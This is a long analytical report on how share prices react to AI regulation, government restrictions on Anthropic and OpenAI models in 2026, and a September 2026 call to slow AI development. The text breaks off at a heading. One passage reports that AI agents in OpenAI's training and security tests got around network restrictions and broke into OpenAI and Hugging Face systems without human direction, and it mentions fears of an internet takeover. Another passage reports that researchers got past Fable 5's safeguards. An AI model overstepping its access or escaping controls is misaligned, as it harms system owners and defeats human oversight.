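Some cryptocurrency exchanges offer futures on the shares of AI labs that are not yet publicly traded. These futures have daily prices, but Taboga (2026) warns in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that thin trading, the design of these markets and the kind of people who use them may limit how much we can learn from the prices. When few people are trading, a few large orders could move the price without any news about the lab.

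### Firms that gained from the EU's AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sets stricter duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a study published by the International Monetary Fund, examined share prices around the announcement. Firms that had a deeper presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns than other firms, even though the law would affect them most.

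The study's explanation is "jurisdictional capital," experience with EU regulation that makes a new rule easier to handle. In line with this, the effect was stronger for high-risk AI, for firms whose EU presence was stable and concentrated, and for firms that had complied with earlier rules. Differences in size, foreign exposure or lobbying did not explain the effect. Firms with a strong EU presence and growing AI staff also later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there.

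A costly rule can make a company more valuable. Suppose two firms sell AI software in Europe at a 10% profit margin. The first earns $80 million on sales of $800 million, and the second earns $20 million on sales of $200 million. A new rule costs the first firm, which already has a compliance department, $12 million a year. It would cost the second $25 million, more than its whole profit, so the second firm leaves the market. If its customers all move to the first firm, that firm earns $100 million minus $12 million, or $88 million. Its profit has risen by a tenth, although the industry's total profit has fallen from $100 million to $88 million.

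The study's main result compares firms with each other, so it can't show whether the proposal raised or lowered the total value of companies using AI. In the example, the first firm would look like a winner even though its industry lost value. The proposal also came three years before the Act became law and before ChatGPT existed, and the study compared firms by whether they were hiring AI staff, not by whether they trained frontier models.

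Still, the same logic could apply to frontier labs. A required review before release costs a lab with hundreds of safety and legal staff relatively little and may keep smaller competitors out, so the lab's shareholders might welcome the rule. A halt that covers only that lab's own model gives it no such advantage.

Other EU rules have had the opposite effect on exposed firms. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* found negative abnormal returns for US companies subject to the EU's sustainability reporting directive at the main steps toward its passage. The paper attributes the losses to higher discount rates, meaning that investors saw the companies' future cash as riskier. A higher discount rate can matter a great deal for a company whose value depends on distant profits. In the previous section's formula for steadily growing cash flow, with 6% growth, raising the discount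 rate from 12% to 12.5% cuts the value by 7.7%, even if the rule costs nothing to follow.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

One event study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), covers an actual deployment halt. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT had broken privacy law, and OpenAI cut off Italian users until April 28. The decision came almost without warning, so there is much less uncertainty about what investors had expected. OpenAI had no listed shares, so the study examined the Italian companies that had lost access.

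They matched 228 Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries in the rest of the EU and the UK. They classed firms in information and professional services as highly exposed because ChatGPT could perform or speed up many of their tasks. The researchers then compared the gap between exposed and other firms in Italy with the same gap elsewhere. Over the four weeks of the ban, exposed Italian firms did 8.7 percentage points worse on this measure.

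More than half of that 8.7-point difference comes from gains outside Italy. Exposed firms beat the rest by 4.7% in the other countries and trailed by about 4% in Italy. The difference measures the ban's effect only if exposed Italian firms would otherwise have made the same gains as those abroad. Other news could also have contributed, because most of the gap within Italy opened after the first three days. In a simpler comparison within Italy, exposed firms fell behind by 1.5% in those three days and by 5.48% over the whole ban.

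Bertomeu and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany had opened their own investigations, but the result was similar when the comparison group included only UK firms. Exposed firms also did not fall behind in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's government debt, so it seems unlikely that they simply react more strongly to bad news about Italy.

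Exposed firms' share prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned to Italy. If investors had worried only about losing the tool for a few weeks, prices should have recovered somewhat. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban had shaken confidence in how Italy would regulate AI in the long run. That would fit the argument that a short halt does most of its damage by changing expectations. But we would also expect no recovery if something other than the ban had caused the fall.

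The Italian stock market as a whole did not react measurably. Younger and smaller firms did about 7% worse than older and larger ones, perhaps because ChatGPT had been helping them catch up. Established companies may have gained from the ban for the same reason. The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), covers financial analysts and market efficiency but does not mention the loss in firm value, so the 8.7% figure relies on the earlier working paper.

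### How investors react to new models

New models arrive much more often than new rules, so researchers can average over many events. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, first posted in June, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and 36 by other developers. They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. They counted a company as highly exposed if, over the previous 13 weeks, its share price had tended to rise when AI use grew unusually fast.

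In the five trading days after a release by one of the five leading developers, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by 1.7%. After Borri and colleagues adjusted for other influences on returns, such as company size and recent price trends, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had smaller effects.

The gap began to open before the leading developers' releases and reached about 3.5% over the period from five days before a release to ten days after it. Leaks or correct guesses by investors could explain the early movement. In either case, share prices include part of a new model's value before anyone can use it. A lab that then delays or withholds the model would disappoint investors who bought shares at those prices.

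However, much of the gain from AI exposure came outside release weeks. Over the whole period, highly exposed companies beat the least exposed by 0.60% a week, and excluding weeks with a leading developer's release reduced this to 0.34%. Investors appear to learn about capability growth gradually, from how much people use the models as well as from launches.

The measure identifies companies whose shares move with AI use, whatever they sell, so these figures do not estimate what a lab gains from a release. Among large US companies, AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, scored highest, and the chipmaker AMD was among the lowest. The technology industry's average was close to zero. The data also cover only about 2% of worldwide AI use and probably overrepresent software developers.

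A rival's release can have a much larger effect on a particular company. Taboga compared two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones: DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The figures are price changes, not adjusted for market movements.

| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
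| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. DeepSeek reported very low training costs, which led investors to doubt that labs would need so many chips, and Nvidia's shares dropped. Kimi K3 was priced like other leading models. Taboga argues that the model changed investors' view of how many companies could supply one of that quality. Zhipu and MiniMax, two labs that sold similar models and had no other large business, had the heaviest losses.

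DeepSeek R1 also shows why a short event window can mislead. DeepSeek released the model on January 20, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after people had tested it and seen how many others were using it. A window of a day or two around the release would have missed one of the largest market reactions to any AI model.

Companies were reporting quarterly results in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chipmakers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore does not treat the price changes as effects of the two models, or even as upper limits on those effects. A rough adjustment is to subtract the change in the Nasdaq 100, which for July 2026 leaves Alphabet down 3.4% and Anthropic's futures up 1.3%. The fall in Anthropic's futures before this adjustment may therefore have reflected a general decline in technology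 stocks that week.

Zhipu's shares fell by more than a third, too much to be explained by the movement of the overall market. Its investors seem to have feared it would lose customers to its new rival. Before Kimi K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring model that anyone could download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI have more loyal customers and sell many products built around their models, so a single rival probably threatens them less. A long halt would weaken that protection, because their customers would have to find another supplier.

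### Regulatory news and capability news compared

*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) offers the most direct comparison, because it applies the same method to both kinds of news. Shen measured how much of companies' conference calls with financial analysts concerned AI, then compared the fifth of companies that discussed it most with the fifth that discussed it least. In the ten trading days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the companies that discussed AI most did 1.49% better than those that discussed it least. In the ten days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, they did 1.84% worse. Both differences were statistically significant.

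The loss after Biden's order shrank when Shen left out large firms, and the gain after ChatGPT shrank when small ones were left out. Shen concludes that regulation mainly threatens companies already well advanced in AI, while a new technology mainly helps those just starting to use it. If so, frontier labs are among the companies with more to lose from rules.

The similar size of the two effects is less informative than it looks. Each estimate comes from one event, and a ten-day window leaves plenty of time for other news to move prices. Both windows also begin the day after the event, so they miss the first day's reaction. The events also differ in kind, because ChatGPT was a finished product, whereas much of Biden's order directed government agencies to write new rules, and President Trump revoked it in early 2025. If investors in 2023 thought the order had only a modest chance of leading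 to strict rules, the 1.84% loss could mean they expected such rules to cause a much larger loss.

Another way to study regulation is to ask whether investors demand a higher average return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about it. If they do, economists call that risk "priced." Yanhui Shen (2026) collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025 for *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* A program sorted the articles' vocabulary into topics, and Shen matched these to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of possible harms from AI. The study matched Monday's returns with the news from Friday to Sunday because articles also appear when markets are closed.

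Four categories had enough matching news to test: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation was priced. The shares most sensitive to news about misinformation earned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for other known influences on returns.

The "misinformation" label is misleading, because the measure came from a single topic that mostly concerned elections, government policy and AI regulation. It peaked around events such as the passage of the AI Act and Biden's order. Yanhui Shen therefore interprets a rise in this news as greater clarity about AI policy. In this view, some companies, particularly those that invest heavily, do better when governments settle the rules, and investors want extra return for the risk that policy stays unclear. If this is right, shareholders could be better off with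 a firm rule than with a long debate over whether to adopt one.

This reading is uncertain because an increase in articles about AI policy might reflect a political fight instead of a settlement. The companies' sensitivity to the news was also unstable. In the month after the sorting, the difference between the most and least sensitive groups was about 5% of what it had been. It's hard to see how investors could demand payment for a risk that shifts so quickly from one company to another.

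Yanhui Shen could not test the category that matters most for safety restrictions (failures and limitations of AI systems) because none of the topics matched it closely enough. Investors may ignore the risk of a serious AI accident, or they may already allow for it, and this study can't show which.

The evidence gives no good reason to think investors care more about new capabilities than about rules. Large one-day share price reactions are more common for new capabilities partly because a release reveals a lot at once, while a rule usually advances through drafts, votes and court cases. Suppose a rival's new model and a new law would each reduce a lab's value by 10%. If the model is a surprise, the shares fall 10% in a day or two, which any event study would detect. If the law becomes 10 percentage points more likely on each of ten occasions, the shares fall by about 1% each time, which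 is too little to stand out from an ordinary day's trading.

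## Government intervention in 2026: share prices and the labs' responses

In June 2026 the US government twice restricted a leading AI lab's newest models. It ordered Anthropic to restrict two models that customers were already using, and two weeks later it had OpenAI limit the launch of a model that was about to go on sale. Both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so if investors' expectations make labs resist restrictions, these two cases are among the most likely to show it.

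### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, eight days after it announced its confidential IPO filing. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against such use, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

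Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to him the same day.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, more than an hour after the US stock market closed. It barred the company from giving Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign national without government approval, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models worldwide. It kept selling its other models. The law firm Greenberg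 Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government let some US organizations have Mythos 5 back on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to general sale on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which inconveniences paying customers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. These measures cost money but don't limit how capable the next model can be.

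### Share prices after the order

US investors could not trade on the news until Monday, June 15. By then President Trump had announced a peace agreement with Iran and oil prices were falling. Technology shares rose sharply that day.

| | Change on June 15 | Compared with the Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +3.2% | +0.1 points |
| Alphabet (at midday) | +3.0% | +0.1 points |
| Nvidia | +3.5% | +0.5 points |
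| Meta | +4.7% | +1.6 points |
| PHLX index of chipmakers | +5.5% | +2.4 points |
| SpaceX | +19.6% | +16.5 points |

The closing prices come from *Stock Market Update* (2026), and the Nasdaq 100's gain of 3.06% comes from Barchart's *Stocks Settle Sharply Higher as US-Iran Peace Deal Spurs Optimism*. Webull reports Alphabet's gain at midday, when the Nasdaq 100 was up 2.9%. The right-hand column only roughly approximates an abnormal return, because it assumes that each share normally moves one for one with the index.

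Amazon and Alphabet, which both own part of Anthropic, rose almost exactly as much as the index. That doesn't show the order was harmless, since a loss at Anthropic would barely affect the share prices of companies that large. The chipmakers' gains are no better as evidence, because their index had dropped 12% between June 3 and June 10 and was already recovering. On Tuesday Nvidia fell 2.4% and AMD 7.3%, which Trading Economics' *US Stock Market Closes Mixed* (2026) attributes to investors taking profits.

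It is unclear how much of SpaceX's large gain on Monday came from the order, because its shares had started trading only on Friday, the day of the order, and one day of trading can't show what a normal Monday would have been. Randewich (2026), in *US stocks end sharply higher, chip index hits fresh record*, attributes the jump to bets that funds would soon have to buy the shares, because SpaceX was about to join several stock indexes and had sold relatively few shares to the public. As the owner of a rival lab, SpaceX might have gained some of Anthropic's customers, but it also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and could have lost a large customer if the halt had lasted.

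The only instrument that tracked Anthropic's own price was a pre-IPO contract on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. It fell about 3.7%, to around $1,627, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk*. The article does not give the dates of the fall. If it all happened over the weekend, when the stock market was closed, the figure needs no adjustment for market movement. The Nasdaq 100 rose 3% on Monday, so if the fall ran through that day's close, it would be closer to 7% relative to the index.

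In the earlier valuation example, delaying all of a lab's cash by three months lowered its shares by 3.5%. A delay of 19 days, the time Fable 5 was off the market, would lower them by only about 0.7%, and the effect on Anthropic should have been smaller still because its other models stayed on sale. If the 3.7% figure is right, traders were therefore allowing for more than the sales lost in those weeks. They may have expected a longer halt, customers who never came back, or more orders like this one. But the market was thin, and most of Anthropic's actual shareholders had no easy way to sell, so the figure is only weak evidence that investors expected some harm and is of little use for estimating how much.

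In Hong Kong, shares in the Chinese lab Zhipu jumped 33% on Monday. Investors may have expected customers to want a supplier that Washington could not cut off. But Zhipu had also announced its most advanced open model so far within hours of Anthropic's withdrawal, and that announcement alone could have raised the shares. The shares fell sharply after Kimi K3 came out a month later, so Zhipu's investors evidently react strongly to news about competitors.

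Commentary on the order was much more dramatic than the change in share prices. The Miami Herald article quotes Barton Crockett, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, who saw an "obvious disruptive risk to the entire AI growth story." Kwok, in *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*, pointed out that investors had little basis for judging the danger, because neither a specific law nor an independent regulator limited what the White House could do. Prices might have moved little because investors expected the dispute to end quickly, or because they did not know how to quantify the risk.

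Anthropic kept attracting partners and researchers while Fable 5 was offline. *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (Couto, 2026) reports that the memory-chip maker Micron announced a strategic agreement with Anthropic on June 22, and that Micron's shares rose 6.8%. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% the same day after John Jumper, a leading researcher at its lab Google DeepMind, decided to join Anthropic. Micron and Jumper probably began their talks with Anthropic before the order, but either could have waited to see how it ended.

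The lifting of the controls also makes a poor event study, because the good news came out gradually. By June 18 *Politico* had reported that the two sides were working on a deal, and an Anthropic executive had told reporters in Seoul that the models would return within days. The partial approval on June 26 was another strong hint. By June 30 investors had probably priced in most of the good news.

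On the night of the order, Kahn wrote in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the order could make investors less enthusiastic about an Anthropic IPO. Five months later, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 55% more than in May. The order clearly did not cut Anthropic off from capital, but revenue had grown a great deal in between, and the valuation might have been higher still without the order.

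### Two accounts of Anthropic's conduct

Officials describe the order as a last resort. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) recounts a frantic 24-hour effort by senior officials to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model voluntarily. Bessent told Dario Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic initially said there was no real issue and it would do nothing. An official adds that the company released the model knowing someone might get around its safeguards.

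Anthropic and sources close to it give a different account. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no sign that it considered Fable 5 a security threat before setting a 90-minute deadline to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence. The company says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the problem.

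These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the order arrived late on Friday afternoon, so officials had about a day at most to persuade Anthropic, and the 90 minutes could have been the last part of that period. Both sides agree that officials wanted action and that Anthropic argued the flaw was minor. They disagree about whether Anthropic refused outright or was still arguing when time ran out. Outsiders can't settle this, because most of the people quoted are anonymous and have an interest in defending one side.

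It's also unclear whether a voluntary withdrawal of Fable 5 would have prevented the order. Before the release, officials learned that Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of having links to China. The White House says it threatened export controls in response. Anthropic's side says Anthropic cut off the company's access as soon as officials asked, without being threatened. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reports that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the order. If so, Anthropic's response on June 12 may have mattered less than officials suggest.

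### Whether investors influenced Anthropic's response

Anthropic had a financial motive to keep Fable 5 on sale. It was about to seek tens of billions of dollars from the public, and its newest product was three days old. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that the cost of training drives labs to seek constant publicity by releasing models with small improvements and warning how dangerous their models might be. They call this part of their argument speculative. It could help explain why Anthropic released Fable 5 when it did and why officials were so ready to believe the worst about the model, but it explains little about how the company behaved on the day of the order.

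Concern for the share price could also have pushed Anthropic to give in. If a voluntary withdrawal would have cost 1% of the company's value and a public order 4%, refusing would have made financial sense only when the chance of an order was below 25%. The government's 90-minute deadline should have made an order look much more likely than that. Refusing makes more sense if giving in would have invited the same demand for every later model. Anthropic made that argument publicly, writing that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Investors would worry about this, but so would engineers who thought the standard was technically unreasonable.

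The engineers had a case. Anthropic says its later tests showed that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same software weaknesses. It also says that government researchers judged both its old and new safeguards to be extremely strong. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but it had support from dozens of security executives, who signed a letter calling the disputed capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. Anthropic had also warned when it released Fable 5, before anyone threatened its sales, that no lab could make safeguards that were impossible to bypass. Its position on June 12 was consistent with that warning.

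Distrust helps explain why neither side gave the other more time. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose." It wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A White House official told Axios that the earlier fight had nothing to do with the June order, but others told Axios that the company and the administration could not communicate.

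The Pentagon dispute is also evidence against investor pressure as a general explanation of Anthropic's conduct. A company concerned above all with revenue growth would have been tempted to sign the contract, but Anthropic gave up federal business and took on a public fight months before its IPO filing. The telecommunications case is less informative. Losing one customer costs far less than losing a flagship product, so a company that cared only about money might also have complied quickly.

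No account of the June calls mentions an investor asking Amodei to hold firm. Amazon is the only investor known to have intervened, and it took its concerns to the government. It had invested at least $13 billion and stood to lose from a halt. But it also sells rival models through its cloud service, which led some analysts to suspect that it did not mind a setback for Anthropic. Others think its researchers were simply alarmed. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, and he told Bessent he was also worried about other labs' models. An investor that competes with a lab, or has millions of customers of its own to protect, may not put the lab's growth above everything else.

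The evidence best supports technical disagreement as the reason Anthropic objected, and distrust as the reason the objection ended in an order so quickly. Investors may still have had an indirect influence. Executives a few months from an IPO would know what a halt might cost without hearing from shareholders, and they would be unlikely to give that cost as their reason for objecting.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

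OpenAI's case is a useful comparison because it too had announced a confidential IPO filing that month. The White House's cyber and science offices asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 partners on June 26.

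| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered a restriction | Asked for one |
| Timing | Three days after general release | Before release |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first | About 20 approved partners |
| Time until general release | 19 days | 13 days |
| The lab's response | Disputed the reason, then complied | Complied, but opposed making it permanent |

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected to stagger the launch, but it did not expect that each customer would need government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company then released the model to everyone on July 9.

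Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that this delay rested on voluntary agreements. Trump's executive order of June 2, which set out a plan for labs to give the government early access to new models, expressly did not authorize mandatory approval. OpenAI could therefore formally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market in one evening.

Sam Altman told staff that a limited release was the best way to make the model widely available as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI said much the same publicly and added that it did not want this kind of approval to become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). This is a commercial reason to accept a restriction, since a lab that needs growth should prefer a two-week delay to a refusal that might hold up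 the release for months.

Investor pressure alone cannot explain why two labs with similar financing and similar plans to go public responded differently. OpenAI had better relations with the administration and more time to talk. It also gave up less, because no customers depended on GPT-5.6 yet. If the government had made the same request of Anthropic before June 9, the company might well have agreed, since it had already chosen to keep an earlier Mythos model off general sale.

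The comparison also suggests that dependence on investors can make a lab more likely to obey the government. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg four days after the Anthropic order that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. A lab in that position still has good reason to oppose the rule itself. Critics of the administration called the arrangement an improvised licensing system, with no published criteria and no way to appeal. Both labs asked for a more predictable process, which their shareholders would probably also want, and Anthropic wanted it set down in regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

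### The reported EU investigations

On Friday, December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. This was the first such news since Anthropic's shares began trading, so it was the first chance to see whether their price reacted.

Even an exact figure for that day's abnormal return would mean little. The shares had traded for only ten days before the report, far too few to estimate how they normally move. An investigation also restricts nothing by itself. If Europe accounts for 15% of Anthropic's value, and the news raised the chance of losing that entire market from 2% to 7%, the shares should fall by 0.75%, less than a twentieth of their 17% rise on the first day of trading. A much larger fall might mean that investors feared rules beyond Europe, but it might equally be the ordinary movement of a newly listed share.

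## Voluntary pauses and the September 2026 call for a slowdown

The government imposed the June restrictions, but over the next six months the labs restricted themselves. OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, Anthropic postponed its next model, and the heads of several labs said that the whole industry should slow down. Because these steps were voluntary, they are a better test of whether investors' expectations keep labs from slowing down.

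### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, about six weeks before Anthropic's prospectus, the company's chief executive called for slower capability growth (Amodei, 2026). Since about that summer, models had been doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to control the results. An incident at OpenAI also alarmed him.

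Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in OpenAI's training and security tests got around network restrictions. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?*, no human directed the individual steps, and OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Amodei thought a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

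Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but only the other two steps would slow progress, and those depended on other labs and governments. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let labs spend time on safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

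Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, also lists Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella as a supporter and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang as a dissenter. *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reports that President Trump told an AI conference the danger was "a hoax."

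Altman soon added that "pacing" did not mean "stopping." Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* that no company had announced any change to its development plans by Monday morning.

### Share prices on September 14

Stock markets could first react on Monday, September 14. Chipmakers fell around the world, while three of their largest customers rose.

| | Change | Measured |
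|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | At the close |
| AMD | −4.4% | At the close |
| Broadcom | −4.8% | At the close |
| ASML (US-listed shares) | −7.3% | At the close |
| SoftBank | Down over 10% | At the close in Tokyo |
| Nasdaq index | −0.6% | At the close |
| Amazon | −1.6% | In the morning |
| Meta | +1.4% | In the morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | In the morning |
| Alphabet | Up almost 2% | In the morning |

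The US closing figures come from 郑 (2026), *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. SoftBank's closing figure comes from Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026). Some outlets reported that SoftBank fell 13%, but Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, explains that this was its largest loss during the day. The morning figures come from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, and the gains may have changed by the close. AMD was down at least 5% in the morning but later recovered some of that loss.

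Nvidia's abnormal return depends on its beta, which measures how much the stock usually moves with the market. If its beta is 1, the Nasdaq's 0.56% fall accounts for 0.56 points of Nvidia's 3.36% fall, leaving an abnormal return of −2.80%. If its beta is 2, the abnormal return is −2.24%. The market would account for the whole fall only if Nvidia's beta were 6, which is far too high for a company of its size. Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion before trading began, so a beta between 1 and 2 implies an abnormal loss of $118 billion to $147 billion.

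That is a lot of money, but not an unusual daily move for the shares. If Nvidia's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, as in the earlier event-study example, a fall would have to reach about 3.9% to be statistically significant. Investors also faced other bad news. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel after attacks on Saudi Arabia, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

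Nvidia's shares lost 8.32% over the five trading days that ended on September 14, but they had already lost about 5.1% in the four days before Amodei's essay. Some of that earlier fall could reflect a safety debate already under way, because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned that week and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. But the S&P 500 also fell for four days in a row before recovering on Friday. Tiarsmith's summary connects an 8% fall at Nvidia and a 7% rise at Meta with the call for a slowdown, although both figures cover a whole week.

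The split between chipmakers' falling shares and their customers' rising ones is better evidence of the call's effect than the size of any one fall. Expensive oil and higher interest rates would not obviously raise Meta's and Microsoft's shares while lowering Broadcom's, but an expectation that labs and cloud companies will buy fewer chips could. Investors seem to have taken a few hours to reach this view. Before US trading opened, Microsoft and Alphabet were down slightly along with everything else, according to ifeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

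Investors probably thought a real slowdown was unlikely. If a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a quarter, an abnormal fall of 2.5% means that investors raised their estimate of the probability of a slowdown by only 10 percentage points. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that until the labs announced a moratorium on training, "they're not actually slowing down."

It's hard to say how long the effect lasted, because the expected interest-rate decision came within days and would have moved the same shares. Any lasting worry did not stop investors from buying $93.5 billion of shares two months later in Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for the slowdown.

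### Who would pay for a slowdown

Luria argues that the split arises because large technology companies could stop building data centers and keep earning money from those they already have. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. Suppose a cloud company's operations bring in $150 billion a year, and it spends $120 billion of that on data centers. Cutting that spending by a quarter would double its leftover cash from $30 billion to $60 billion, while its suppliers would lose $30 billion in sales.

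Dan Ives, another technology analyst, emphasized competition instead, arguing that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Both explanations fit Meta's rise, since it spends heavily on data centers and is trying to overtake the leading labs. They fit Amazon less well, because it buys enormous numbers of chips and still fell. Amazon also rents computing capacity to Anthropic under a ten-year contract, so it may lose sales if Anthropic trains less.

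Companies that make chips or build data centers therefore have the clearest financial reason to oppose a slowdown. Jensen Huang's public position matches Nvidia's interest. According to 郑, he said on the day of the sell-off that the panic presented a false choice between rapid innovation and safety. An index fund has a weaker reason to object, because it owns shares in both groups and its gains on Microsoft offset some of its losses on Nvidia.

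SoftBank is more exposed than any index fund. Analysts cited by Xinhua attributed the fall in its shares to Altman's statement, published the same weekend, that OpenAI would not list in 2026. *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar thought the fall probably reflected the chance of regulators slowing AI development. Nobody can separate the two causes, because investors learned of both before Monday morning.

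SoftBank had reason to dislike both pieces of news. It had secured an $11.87 billion loan for its investment in OpenAI, and a later listing meant it would have to wait longer before it could easily sell shares to repay its debts. The loan was larger than the $10 billion SoftBank had sought, so its lenders were still willing to finance AI.

The suppliers' later conduct suggests that they were not very alarmed. In November, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron were among the buyers of Anthropic's non-voting shares. They might have bought them only to keep a large customer, but they would have been less likely to do so if they had expected to lose much business because of Amodei's views on pacing.

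### OpenAI's two pauses

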